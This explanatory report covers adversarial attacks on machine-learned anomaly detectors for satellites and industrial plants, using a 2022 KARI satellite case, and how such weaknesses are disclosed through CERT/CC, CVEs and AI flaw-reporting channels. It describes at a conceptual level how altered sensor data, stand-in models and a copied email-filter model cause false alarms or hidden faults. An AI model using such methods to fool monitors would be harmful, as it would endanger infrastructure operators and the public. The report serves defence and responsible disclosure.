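# Reporting weaknesses in machine-learned infrastructure monitors: who must act, when to publish and who is responsible

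## What is a learned anomaly detector, and what counts as a vulnerability in one?

A learned anomaly detector is a machine-learning model that monitors equipment. Engineers train it on records of normal operation, and it raises an alarm when new data differ too much from those records. Operators of satellites, power plants, waterworks and other infrastructure use such detectors because a large installation produces more sensor data than its staff can read. Since at least 2019, researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to the sensor data can make many of these models give wrong results. Whoever finds such a weakness has to decide whom to tell and when to publish, and the organisation that relies on the detector has to decide what to do in the meantime.

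Automatic alarms are much older than machine learning. Traditional alarms use fixed limits. For example, engineers decide that the pressure in a pipe should stay between 4 and 6 bar, and any reading outside that range sets off an alarm. Fixed limits are inexpensive and easy to understand, but they miss faults that stay inside the range. A pressure of 5.6 bar might be normal while a tank fills and a sign of trouble an hour later. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) classifies 41% of 105 past anomalies on a NASA satellite and the Curiosity Mars rover as this type, where a value is odd only in its context.

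### From sensor reading to alarm

The detector that Hundman and colleagues built at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory is a good specimen, because each step is simple.

1. Readings arrive on a channel, meaning one stream of measurements such as a temperature or a voltage. The model takes in the last 250 values, along with a record of the commands that engineers sent to the spacecraft.
2. From these it predicts the next value.
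3. When the real value arrives, the software takes the difference between the two, ignoring the sign. If the reading is *y* and the prediction is *ŷ*, the error is |*y* − *ŷ*|. The software then smooths the errors over time, since abrupt but harmless changes produce brief spikes.
4. The software compares the smoothed error with a threshold, which it sets from recent errors: their average plus some multiple of their standard deviation (the usual measure of spread).
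5. If the error is above the threshold, an engineer gets an alert.

Some detectors reconstruct readings instead of predicting them. The model compresses the current readings into a shorter summary and then tries to rebuild them from it. Because it was trained only on normal data, it rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests an anomaly, as a large prediction error does in the detectors described above.

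Suppose, ignoring smoothing, that a model predicts an outlet pressure of 5.0 bar for a water pump, and the alarm sounds when the error exceeds 0.3 bar. A sensor reading of 5.1 bar gives an error of 0.1, which is too small to trigger the alarm, but a reading of 5.4 gives an error of 0.4, which does trigger it. A pressure of 5.4 bar may be safe. The alarm means only that the model did not predict it, and somebody still has to find out why.

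Who that somebody is depends on where the detector is installed. Pumps, valves and the computers that run them are operational technology (OT), meaning devices that monitor or control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, sorts the uses of AI by the levels of the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into layers.

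| Level | What sits there | Example uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of data for training models and identifying large deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or for keeping equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and control screens for one process | Detecting early signs of equipment anomalies and alerting staff |
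| 3 | Site-wide systems, including data archives | Predicting maintenance needs, recommending actions to staff |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Anomaly and threat detection on combined plant and office data |

A wrong alarm at level 2 appears on a screen, and the person watching can check a gauge, but at level 1 the output may go directly to a controller. The agencies urge caution with AI that acts directly on the process, because a problem can escalate before anyone in the control room notices.

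### False alarms and missed anomalies

A detector can fail by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or by not raising one when something is (a missed anomaly). Someone who can alter its data can cause either kind of failure.

Suppose the pump is working normally at 5.1 bar, and an intruder changes the reading to 5.4 on its way to the detector. The error becomes 0.4, the detector raises an alarm, and staff look for a fault that does not exist. Or suppose a valve sticks and the true pressure climbs to 5.6. The correct reading would give an error of 0.6 and trigger an alarm. If the intruder changes the reading to 5.2, the error is 0.2 and the detector raises no alarm.

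A large enough falsified reading would fool a fixed limit too, but much smaller changes can fool a learned detector. The detector calculates its prediction of 5.0 bar from earlier readings, often from many sensors, and slight changes to all of them can add up to a large shift in the prediction. If they push it from 5.0 to 5.5 while the pump runs normally at 5.1, the alarm sounds even though the latest reading is practically true. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) capped their changes at a tenth of a standard deviation. For a pump whose pressure normally has a standard deviation of 0.2 bar, that is 0.02 bar, which nobody looking at a chart would notice.

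A missed anomaly can lead to the loss of a spacecraft, but false alarms also matter because they can far outnumber real anomalies. The NASA system processed over a million values a day. If it wrongly flagged one value in 100,000, it would raise about ten false alarms a day, while real anomalies might occur only once in several days. This is why CISA and its partners tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real events. They also warn that alarm errors can cause needless shutdowns, distract staff and lead to further human mistakes. Hundman and colleagues found that investigating even a couple of false alarms could discourage engineers from using the system. An attacker who can cause only false alarms may therefore also cause real anomalies to be missed, because staff may start to ignore the alarms.

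Reducing false alarms usually increases missed anomalies, and vice versa. When Hundman and colleagues added a step that discards weak alarms, their percentages imply that false alarms fell from about 93 to 12, while the number of real anomalies detected fell from 89 to 84 out of 105, a small loss for such a large reduction in false alarms. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), anomaly detection needs very low rates of both errors, and trying to achieve both at once leaves models susceptible to attack.

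### Vulnerability, inaccuracy, drift and bugs

False alarms that no attacker caused are not a security problem, so "vulnerability" has to mean something narrower than "the detector can be wrong". *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), Carnegie Mellon University's long-established clearing house for reports of security flaws. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that makes it possible to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. For an anomaly detector, the unwritten policy is that the condition of the equipment, not an outsider, should determine whether the alarm sounds. An adversarial vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone cause a wrong output by deliberately altering the input data.

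By contrast, if the pump runs at 5.4 bar on cold mornings and the model never fully learned that pattern, the resulting false alarm is ordinary inaccuracy. NIST leaves such failures out of its catalogue of attacks because no adversary is involved.

Drift is a change in the world that the model's training data does not reflect. For example, the operator installs a new pump and the normal pressure becomes 5.3 bar, but the model still predicts 5.0. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on fresh data, and the NASA team did this every three days.

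A software bug is a mistake in the code around or beneath the model. Spring and colleagues give the example of a buffer overflow, a memory-handling error, in the machine-learning library TensorFlow. Such a bug can be a serious security vulnerability, but a programmer can find the faulty lines and issue a patch.

An adversarial vulnerability may exist without any faulty lines of code. The code does what its programmers intended and the model performs well on data nobody has tampered with, but an altered input still produces the wrong answer. Spring and colleagues locate such weaknesses in the algorithm rather than in any particular product. They note that existing processes for handling vulnerabilities work well for bugs in machine-learning libraries but have rarely been used for flaws in algorithms. Because the flaw is in the algorithm, different products built on the same published method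 may share it, and the operator will often have to settle for a mitigation, which reduces the harm without removing the cause, or for a fallback such as fixed alarm limits.

The line between vulnerabilities and other faults is not always clear. CERT/CC lists changes in the environment as a possible cause of vulnerabilities, so a model that has drifted badly could become vulnerable if an intruder learned where it had stopped working. The useful test is whether somebody can exploit the weakness on purpose.

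### What an attacker needs

To exploit such a vulnerability, an attacker needs access to the data and some knowledge of the model. In the scenario of Tariq and colleagues, the attacker gets access by compromising a sensor or the data link that carries its readings. Security researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the model, black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing, and gray-box for anything in between. Tariq and colleagues concede that full knowledge is unrealistic for most of the systems they studied, which sit behind firewalls. They tested the white-box case anyway, which is reasonable because, as NIST explains, it measures how a system would hold up against the worst possible adversary.

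Treating the worst case as a forecast is less reasonable. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that academic attacks routinely skip the hard part, which is getting in. They critique a 2023 paper on hospital staff who snoop in patient records and hide it from an anomaly detector. When the snooper could see only part of the access logs, the success rate for the requests meant as cover fell from 100% to 25%. Even that partial view included nearly 25,000 requests, while a doctor working seven days a week would see about 140. They say that an attacker with the access these attacks assume is a sign of a larger security failure than a weak model.

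This objection is strong for detectors that look for worn bearings and failing batteries. An intruder who can rewrite a power plant's sensor data has already defeated several other defences, and may have easier ways to do damage. The objection is weaker for detectors installed to catch intruders, since they are meant to work during a break-in. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, 2019) examined detectors of this second type. Black-box attacks worked against three model designs, and a demonstration on a real industrial testbed showed that concealment was feasible in real time.

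A testbed is much closer to a working plant than a public dataset is. A result on a public dataset shows that the model has the weakness, but not whether anyone could reach the model's inputs, whether the operator uses the same threshold and a freshly trained version, or whether another alarm or a sceptical engineer would catch the error. Even without an attacker, a detector's performance in service can differ from its published figures. Hundman and colleagues warned that their test results were too optimistic compared with the live system, partly because the test assumed one anomaly every five days on each channel. Some evidence falls between dataset and plant. Tariq and colleagues, for example, used recorded satellite telemetry to test a method that the satellite's operator had in service. Confirmation in a running system is stronger evidence, but a dataset result can be enough to justify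 a private warning.

### The parties, and coordinated disclosure

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, describes the main roles in handling such a warning. The finder is the person or team who discovers the weakness and usually reports it. The supplier, which CERT/CC calls the vendor, develops, maintains or provides the detector as a product. The operator runs the infrastructure and relies on the detector. CERT/CC calls it the deployer, the party that must apply a fix or take other protective action. A coordinator is a third party, often a national cybersecurity centre, that passes reports between finders and those affected. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* is an American example, backed by legal authority to receive information about vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure.

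Machine learning adds model authors, who design and publish the detection method, to the parties on CERT/CC's main list. They may have no product or customers. Hundman and colleagues released their code for anyone to use, and authors who do that cannot be sure who has put it into service. One organisation can also hold several roles. For example, an operator that builds its own detector is also its own supplier.

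Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the practice of telling people who can reduce the risk from a vulnerability before telling the public. CERT/CC treats it as a process in which everyone involved keeps asking what they should do with what they know about the vulnerability, who else needs to know what, and when. Publication is one step, and the work can continue long after it.

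## What happened when researchers found a weakness in a Korean satellite monitor?

In 2022 Tariq and colleagues reported that slight changes to satellite telemetry could make an anomaly detector at the Korea Aerospace Research Institute (KARI) treat normal data as abnormal. KARI is a government institute that operates South Korean satellites. The researchers said that the detector was in service there, that its designers reproduced the problem on the installed system, and that the system was offline by the time they wrote up the disclosure. Two of the three researchers who found the weakness had helped design the detector. Published accounts disagree about which satellite it monitored and whether it was ever more than a prototype.

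### Where the detector came from

Tariq, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced the detector, CLMPPCA, in *Detecting Anomalies in Space Using Multivariate Convolutional LSTM with Mixtures of Probabilistic PCA*. They developed it on 22 million telemetry samples that KARI had collected over ten months from KOMPSAT-2, an Earth-observation satellite, and planned to put it into service in late 2019.

KOMPSAT-2 was fully operational in January 2019, in its 13th year of service, according to eoPortal's *KOMPSAT-2 (Korea Multi-Purpose Satellite-2) / Arirang-2*. Age makes a satellite harder to monitor. In *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations*, Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer (2023) of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) explain that readings drift as batteries and other hardware gradually wear out, and that engineers regard most of this drift as normal. A useful detector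 has to detect real faults without flagging normal drift.

Like the NASA detector, CLMPPCA works by prediction. It condenses a stretch of recent telemetry into a list of numbers and predicts what should come next, using a neural network that follows patterns over time and across channels, together with a statistical model that groups similar data. Its alarm threshold is based on a moving average. KARI's data covered ten satellite subsystems with 4 to 35 channels each, and the designers trained a separate model for each subsystem.

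### The experiment

In 2022, Tariq and colleagues tested three detectors, including CLMPPCA, which they picked partly because KARI had it in service. They used two existing attacks from image recognition research, one quick and one slower but stronger, and argued that there was no point in devising anything cleverer if a simple attack was enough. They also pointed out that both attacks were already well known when the detectors' designers published them. CLMPPCA's designers included Tariq and Woo, who could have run the same test in 2019.

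They tried each method in both white-box and black-box settings. For the black-box tests, they used a simpler stand-in model to prepare the altered data, then gave that data to CLMPPCA. The table shows the prediction errors under the stronger method, with the increase over the normal error in brackets.

| Subsystem | No attack | Attacker knows the model | Attacker uses a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
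| 1 | 0.025 | 0.688 (28×) | 0.333 (13×) |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.748 (37×) | 0.382 (19×) |
| 3 | 0.646 | 11.20 (17×) | 5.216 (8×) |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.205 (11×) | 0.135 (8×) |
| 5 | 0.078 | 2.459 (32×) | 1.301 (17×) |
| 6 | 0.081 | 3.391 (42×) | 1.630 (20×) |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.430 (15×) | 0.206 (7×) |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.231 (15×) | 0.139 (9×) |
| 9 | 0.043 | 1.798 (42×) | 1.105 (26×) |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.555 (5×) | 0.249 (2×) |

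The researchers write in the paper that the error rose "up to twentyfold", which understates their own results. The method that used full knowledge of the model raised the error more than twentyfold in five of the ten subsystems, and about 42-fold in two of those. The weaker method passed twentyfold in three subsystems. The median increase was about 22-fold, so perhaps "up to" should have been "about".

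The black-box figures depend on the attacker having data similar to the real model's training data, which is needed to build a good stand-in. Tariq and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get this data from a public source or by probing the system, but they concede that this may not hold for a closed system. KARI's telemetry is proprietary, and access requires security clearance. The 0.333 in subsystem 1 therefore describes an attacker who lacks the model but has the means to build a decent imitation of it.

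### Did the detector raise alarms on everything?

A larger error matters only if it crosses the threshold. The researchers report that it always did in the white-box tests, so CLMPPCA classified all the data as anomalous. They plot one example and warn that an attacker could produce false alarms at will. They are probably right that the error always crossed the threshold, but the evidence is weaker than the table of errors suggests.

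The researchers did not publish the alarm thresholds. Errors in different subsystems are not comparable (subsystem 3 has a larger error on a normal day than subsystem 8 has under attack), so readers cannot tell from the table alone which increases were large enough to trigger an alarm. A 42-fold increase would cross almost any sensible threshold, but the fivefold increase in subsystem 10 is less certain to do so. For the black-box tests on CLMPPCA, the researchers report only the errors, not the alarms.

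The other problem is a score that does not fit. The researchers left detection scores out of the table to save space and explained that the F1 score was 0.50 for every subsystem. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of real anomalies that trigger an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About 1% of the KARI data was anomalous, so a detector that raises an alarm on everything would have a precision of 0.01, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.02. One way to get 0.50 is to take a detector with the opposite failure, one that never raises an alarm, and average its F1 scores on the normal and the anomalous data, which would be about 0.995 and 0.

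The wording is confusing too. Tariq and colleagues write that CLMPPCA "fails to predict any anomalies" because its error is always above the threshold, even though an error above the threshold is what makes it predict an anomaly. If the moving average includes the most recent errors, a long attack would raise the threshold along with the errors, and the alarms might die down after a while.

A detector that always raises an alarm is still as useless as one that never does, but the two failures call for different responses from an operator. Staff would notice constant alarms almost at once and stop relying on the detector. An attacker could put the monitor out of action this way, but not without being noticed.

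Hiding a real fault would be more dangerous, but the researchers did not clearly show that they could do this against CLMPPCA. They came closer with another detector, MTAD-GAT, which flagged fewer anomalies than usual in data from the Curiosity Mars rover when it was attacked. Its F1 score on that data fell from 0.950 to 0.687. The F1 score of the third detector, MSCRED, fell from 0.890 to 0.492 on synthetic data. The weakness was evidently not limited to KARI's detector.

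### The disclosure

Tariq and colleagues describe what they did about the finding in a short ethics statement. Together with the rest of the paper, it gives this sequence:

1. The researchers downloaded the CLMPPCA code from GitHub, a website for sharing code.
2. They asked the CLMPPCA authors for the telemetry. After KARI's security clearance they received it, along with some code that the authors had deliberately kept private.
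3. They found the weakness and told the CLMPPCA authors. Elsewhere in the paper they write that they informed KARI.
4. The CLMPPCA authors reproduced the result on the deployed system, using the same attacks.
5. The system went offline "for the time being", while the authors and other KARI developers investigated defences.
6. The researchers published the paper, with a link to their attack code but without the KARI data. The conference, CIKM 2022, took place in Atlanta from 17 to 21 October.

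The fourth step provides the most valuable evidence because it links the weakness to the installed system, not just to recorded data. It does not show that an outsider could have reached the system, because the researchers do not describe anyone altering a live sensor or data link. The designers may have fed altered recordings into the installed software. The statement also contains no figures from this second test.

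The ethics statement also gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell whether KARI had a year's warning or a few weeks'. This is one of several omissions that matter when judging the statement. The order of events is clear, though. The researchers first warned KARI privately, the detector was offline before they published, and they published while the search for a defence was still going on.

The paper is inconsistent even about whether the detector was running. CLMPPCA is "currently" in use at KARI according to the introduction and the description of the detectors, but offline according to the ethics statement. The most likely explanation is that the researchers wrote the earlier passages before the shutdown and never updated them.

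### Finders who had helped to design the detector

Tariq is the first author and Woo the last author of both papers, although the ethics statement reads as though one team had written to another it did not know. The 2022 paper's only other author, Le, had not worked on the original. Tariq's GitHub account hosts the CLMPPCA code.

Anonymous review may explain the wording. Many computer science conferences require researchers to hide their names from reviewers and to discuss their own earlier work as if someone else had done it. A passage written that way could easily remain in the final version.

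"The authors" could also mean the KARI staff who worked on the 2019 paper. Tariq and colleagues mention the CLMPPCA paper's authors "and other KARI developers", and the word "other" implies that those authors were KARI developers too. Three of the paper's seven authors, Myeongshin Lee, Okchul Jung and Daewon Chung, are listed as KARI staff on later publications. On this reading, two university researchers told their former co-authors at the institute that the system they had built together had a weakness. This seems the most natural reading, and it is compatible with the anonymous-review explanation.

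Testing one's own work is proper, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing the result, but the overlap limits what other finders can learn from the case. Tariq and Woo already knew people inside KARI who had reason to take them seriously. A stranger with the same suspicion might have had trouble getting the telemetry, or even finding out that KARI used the detector. The reproduction on the deployed system was also not an independent check, because the people who carried it out came from the same circle of collaborators as the people who reported the weakness.

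### Which satellite, and was it really in service?

The 2019 paper is about KOMPSAT-2. In the 2022 paper, Tariq and colleagues attribute the same data to KOMPSAT-5, a different satellite. This is almost certainly a mistake. They state that they obtained the private dataset from the 2019 paper, and their 4,405,636 training samples and 17,622,546 test samples add up to 22,028,182, which matches the original 22 million. Schlag and colleagues also connect the detector with KOMPSAT-2.

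It is less clear whether the detector was fully in service. Schlag and colleagues call it "a prototype for anomaly detection for KOMPSAT-2" in a paper that describes DLR's own detector as operational and in routine use. They run satellites themselves and would know the difference. But their remark is a single sentence in a survey of related work, and it cites the CLMPPCA designers' own publication. They also wrote in 2023 that the prototype was in use, although the 2022 paper had already reported the system offline, so they were probably relying on an older description.

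*ITAD* (2020), by Shin, Lee and colleagues, presents a second method for finding anomalies in KOMPSAT-2 telemetry, designed mainly to reduce false alarms. All seven of its authors had also worked on CLMPPCA. They reported that they had "successfully deployed" ITAD in real KOMPSAT-2 operations. Within about three years, the same people had announced a plan to deploy CLMPPCA on this satellite, reported deploying ITAD, and then reported that CLMPPCA was in service. KARI may have run both side by side, or tried one after the other.

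The researchers' statement that CLMPPCA was installed at KARI is credible, because they worked with the people who ran it. But "deployed" can describe anything from software that an engineer glances at once a week to a system that staff depend on during every pass of the satellite, and how much KARI depended on CLMPPCA is unknown. This matters a good deal when judging whether switching it off was the right decision, because losing an experimental aid does much less harm than losing the main alarm.

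### What KARI did afterwards

KARI's later publications suggest that the detector supplemented the institute's ordinary alarms rather than replaced them. *High Performance Long-Term Telemetry Analysis System for KARI LEO Satellite* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes how KARI monitored its satellites five months after the Atlanta conference. Software compared telemetry with fixed limits stored in a database, and operators used their own knowledge to judge whether a satellite was behaving normally. KOMPSAT-2 and KOMPSAT-5 were both still flying then.

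Two of this account's writers, Myeongshin Lee and Daewon Chung, had helped to create CLMPPCA, but the account does not mention it. It refers to AI only as a future plan for automating judgements about a satellite's condition. This would be strange if a learned detector had been central to KARI's operations a year earlier. However, the account is about a system for analysing long-term trends, and its writers may have seen no reason to mention an experimental detector that had been switched off.

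Two years later, *Long-Term Trend Analysis System for Low Earth Orbit Satellites* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) described software that tracks about 150 to 200 measurements per satellite and checks them against preset limits. The battery voltage on KOMPSAT-3, for example, must stay between 32.4 and 49.2 volts. Two of the CLMPPCA designers, Myeongshin Lee and Okchul Jung, also worked on this paper, which again describes no learned detector.

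Neither KARI nor the researchers appear to have published a follow-up on CLMPPCA itself. It is not publicly known whether anyone found a workable defence, or whether KARI returned the detector to service or retired it. The finding is therefore best read as a 2022 result about the system at that time, not as evidence that the weakness exists at KARI today.

The cooperation continued after the episode. Tariq, Woo and KARI's Daewon Chung wrote the 2023 workshop paper *Anomaly and Novelty detection for Satellite and Drone systems (ANSD'23)* with a fourth author. KARI also kept working on learned detectors. In October 2024 its researcher Hyojung Ahn presented *A Study on AI-based system anomaly detection and monitoring method*, which used data from South Korea's lunar orbiter.

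By then another learned detector, SalAD, had reportedly been deployed on two KARI satellites, KOMPSAT-3A and KOMPSAT-5. Lee and Woo, who introduced SalAD and reported the deployment in *Saliency-Aware Time Series Anomaly Detection for Space Applications* (2024), had both worked on CLMPPCA, which monitored the health of a satellite's equipment. SalAD looks for unexpected disturbances in the six numbers that describe a satellite's orbit, so it is not a repaired version of CLMPPCA.

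Lee and Woo summarise tests on KARI's orbital data and four benchmark datasets, but none with deliberately altered data. Such a test would have been an obvious choice, given what Woo had helped to show two years earlier. Outsiders cannot easily run one on the satellites' own data, because the public code repository, *SalAD*, lists the KOMPSAT-3A and KOMPSAT-5 data as "TBA".

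## Who should be told: the model's authors, the supplier or the operator?

In the Korean case, the researchers had little trouble deciding whom to tell because two of them already knew people at KARI. More often, the model's authors, the supplier and the operator are separate organisations, and whoever finds a weakness may know only one of them.

Security researchers normally tell the supplier first. CISA explains in *Engaging Security Researchers Embracing See Something Say Something Culture* that the producer of widely used software is usually best placed to fix a bug in it. The supplier has the source code and a list of customers, and one patch can protect all of them.

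Telling the supplier works if the finder can identify one and the supplier can repair the fault. With a learned detector, either condition can fail. An operator may have built the detector from a published paper, in which case there is no outside supplier. If there is a supplier, it may have nothing to patch. It might be able to retrain the model, but the operator usually holds the plant's data, and only the operator can decide whether its staff should keep relying on the detector in the meantime.

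### A vulnerability without an owner

CERT/CC faced this problem when it published vulnerability note VU#425163 on 19 March 2020. The note is about gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to reduce its errors. According to the note, if a model trained this way gives an input *x* the label *y*, an attacker can find another input, *x′*, that differs from *x* by less than a small amount *ε* but receives a completely different label, *y′*.

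Strictly, the note covers only classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. Most of the detectors described so far work differently. But engineers usually train them by gradient descent too, and "alarm" and "no alarm" are in effect two classes, so these detectors probably have the same weakness.

Notifying suppliers is one of CERT/CC's main jobs, but it notified none about VU#425163 because the note described no particular product. CERT/CC also knew of no specific practical solution. It observed that suppliers tend not to reveal which algorithms they use, which makes it hard to work out which suppliers are affected.

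CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* considers whom to tell in a section headed "Who Owns an Algorithm?" The original paper's researchers might find the weakness interesting, but they did not deploy the algorithm, and another paper from them would not fix the systems that use it. The developers who built those systems could do more if they could be identified.

Gradient descent is an extreme example, since nearly every neural network depends on it. A method such as CLMPPCA has known authors and a code page, so someone who finds a weakness at least has somewhere to report it, even if the authors cannot identify its users.

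Even a supplier that can be identified and contacted may not be ready to handle a report. CERT/CC often meets companies that are strong in safety engineering and regulatory compliance but weak in internet security, and that have never dealt with an outside researcher. Many makers of industrial equipment probably fit that description.

### What a public identifier would change

Most well-known software vulnerabilities have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public number that identifies the fault unambiguously. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only vulnerabilities that have one, and organisations use scanning tools that rely on these numbers to find what they need to patch. If a weakness has no number, the people who run the equipment may never hear of it, even if it is well known among researchers.

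Spring and colleagues, three of whom had also written VU#425163, asked what would happen if weaknesses in machine learning received CVE numbers. They first considered assigning a number to an algorithm. The CVE rules at the time appeared to allow this, because under them a design that nobody could implement securely received a single number, and nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. One number would therefore cover every system trained that way.

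A vulnerability number would not have helped operators much. They could not have looked up which products it applied to, or found them with a scanner. Many organisations also have a policy of fixing numbered vulnerabilities promptly, and this one had no fix. The severity score would not have helped much either. The standard scale, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10 and is based on the reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues arrived at 10.0 because gradient descent might be used in a car that could crash, and the same score would apply to its use in a spam filter. Several CERT/CC staff preferred to call the problem a category of weakness, and the paper does not settle the question.

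Their second idea was to assign each number to a single trained model. A trained model has a specific version, so advice about it can be precise. Their example was a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides the wearer from two popular person-detection models. An operator worried about that shirt could switch to infrared cameras, which are much harder to fool with a print. The researchers expected several hundred such numbers a year at most, compared with about 20,000 CVEs of all kinds in 2019. But they worried that model authors would see a number as a black mark and stop sharing their models.

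Even the second idea is hard to apply to infrastructure detectors. The NASA team retrained its models every three days, and Spring and colleagues suggest that very short-lived models might not warrant a CVE number. The rules they worked from also excluded products that are neither publicly available nor open to licensing, so CVEs are mainly useful for products that somebody sells. Those rules would exclude most models that an operator trains for its own use, probably including the ones installed at KARI.

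### The Proofpoint email filter

Proofpoint Email Protection is such a product. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers got past this commercial filter by copying its model and using the copy to learn how to write emails that the real filter scored favourably. They presented the work at the DerbyCon security conference in 2019. The CVE identifier followed on 30 March 2020, at least three months after the talk (NIST, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, 2020).

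Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, call this the first CVE for a problem caused by a machine-learning model. Spring and colleagues mention another possible first, also with a 2019 number, for a weakness in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by improving its models. Other cases got no CVE, including one in which the company Skylight Cyber found a way around Cylance's malware detector and CERT/CC published a note about it.

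In *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint accepted that the finding affected all versions of Email Protection but disputed its importance. The company updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that the researchers had not copied. It rated the severity low, at 3.7. A supplier has an obvious interest in a low score, but a copied model does go out of date when the original changes, so the objection has some force. The gap between this score and the hypothetical 10.0 for gradient descent also shows how much severity depends on where a model is installed.

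Proofpoint recommended that customers change a setting so that fewer scores would leak, and offered an optional second change that would remove the scores from emails. Customers therefore had to act even though the supplier and product were known and the weakness had a CVE number. A supplier that kept the report private while looking for a better model would have left them exposed to a risk they could have reduced quickly.

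### Do researchers still publish without warning?

Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adversarial machine-learning research worked under a "zero notification paradigm", in which researchers usually published attacks without first warning the people who developed or used the algorithm. They were giving an informed impression rather than a count, and they expected this practice to clash with the habits of security teams.

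This is less true now. Cattell and colleagues cite a 2023 attack on ChatGPT whose finders gave OpenAI 90 days' private notice, and the researchers in the Korean case warned KARI before they published. But both groups had an obvious organisation to contact. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many researchers who look for flaws in AI still did not know what reporting channels existed, and that people often posted jailbreaks (prompts that make a chatbot ignore its rules) straight to social media.

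None of these works counts how many papers on adversarial attacks involved a private warning. A reasonable guess is that such warnings are now normal for famous products but still uncommon for published methods. This may be partly for an innocent reason, which is that a researcher who breaks five detectors on a public dataset may not see the result as a vulnerability in any real system, since the experiment involves no operator.

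### Reporting flaws as well as vulnerabilities

Cattell and colleagues propose a wider category than "vulnerability". They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour of a model that falls outside its stated intent and scope, whether or not an attacker is involved. The developer would state the intent and scope in a model card, which also describes how well the model should perform and its known limits. A finder would submit examples that contradict the card, and the developer would check whether they support the claim and whether the problem is in scope. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel.

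Suppose the model card for a pump detector lists a maximum of one false alarm a week, and an engineer finds that the detector raises one every cold morning. This ordinary inaccuracy would count as a flaw even though it isn't an adversarial vulnerability, and the operator would want to hear about it.

Cattell and colleagues also have a sensible answer to the worry that developers would be overwhelmed by reports of ordinary mistakes. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is nearly worthless, but a report of an easy, repeatable way past the filter is valuable. Likewise, a report of a reliable way to cause false alarms is much more valuable than a report of a single false alarm.

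The developer writes the card, which is the proposal's weak point. In one of the sample statements, the developer lists a certain kind of adversarial input as a known vulnerability of an image model and tells users to avoid the model in sensitive applications. A supplier of anomaly detectors could write a similar sentence and use it to reject every report about altered sensor data as out of scope. The operator would at least have the limitation in writing before buying, which most operators don't get today, but the finder would still need somewhere else to send the report.

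### How ready are the recipients?

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied what AI suppliers promise to do with reports. They searched for the disclosure policies of 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), not even an email address for security problems. About 40% offered rewards for valid reports, and about 16% accepted reports without paying. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

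The share of companies without a reporting channel differed greatly by type. It was 8% among companies that provide large general-purpose models and 68% among those that sell data-science and machine-learning platforms. The platforms are closer to the tools that an operator might use to build a detector. Piao and colleagues suggest that such products may be harder for attackers to reach. That may be true, but it does not help a finder who has a report to send.

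Four of the five companies that did mention adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) accepted reports about them. Such a small number is better evidence of how rarely companies address the subject than of how they treat it. A policy that does not mention AI does not mean that the company refuses such reports. The software company Cursor, for example, had fixed AI vulnerabilities although its policy did not refer to them. The sample leans towards mainstream AI companies, so a specialist maker of turbine monitors could handle reports better or worse.

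Piao and colleagues recommend that a company whose product contains somebody else's model should either forward reports to the model's provider or tell finders what the product depends on. This suits infrastructure well. If suppliers of detectors did this, finders would no longer have to guess which published method a detector uses.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 channels for reporting AI problems, run by AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Only 3 allowed anonymous reports, and 8 coordinated with other organisations after receiving a report. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Four of the 12 channels belonged to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and covered only those companies' systems, so they do not apply to a weakness in a waterworks monitor. The table shows four that accept reports about any system.

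| Form | What it covers | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Security incidents | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents of all kinds | No | 15 | 53 |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | Yes | 7 | 19 |

CERT/CC's form looks like the best fit for a finder who has a weakness to report but no incident, though Longpre and colleagues examined only one of CISA's forms.

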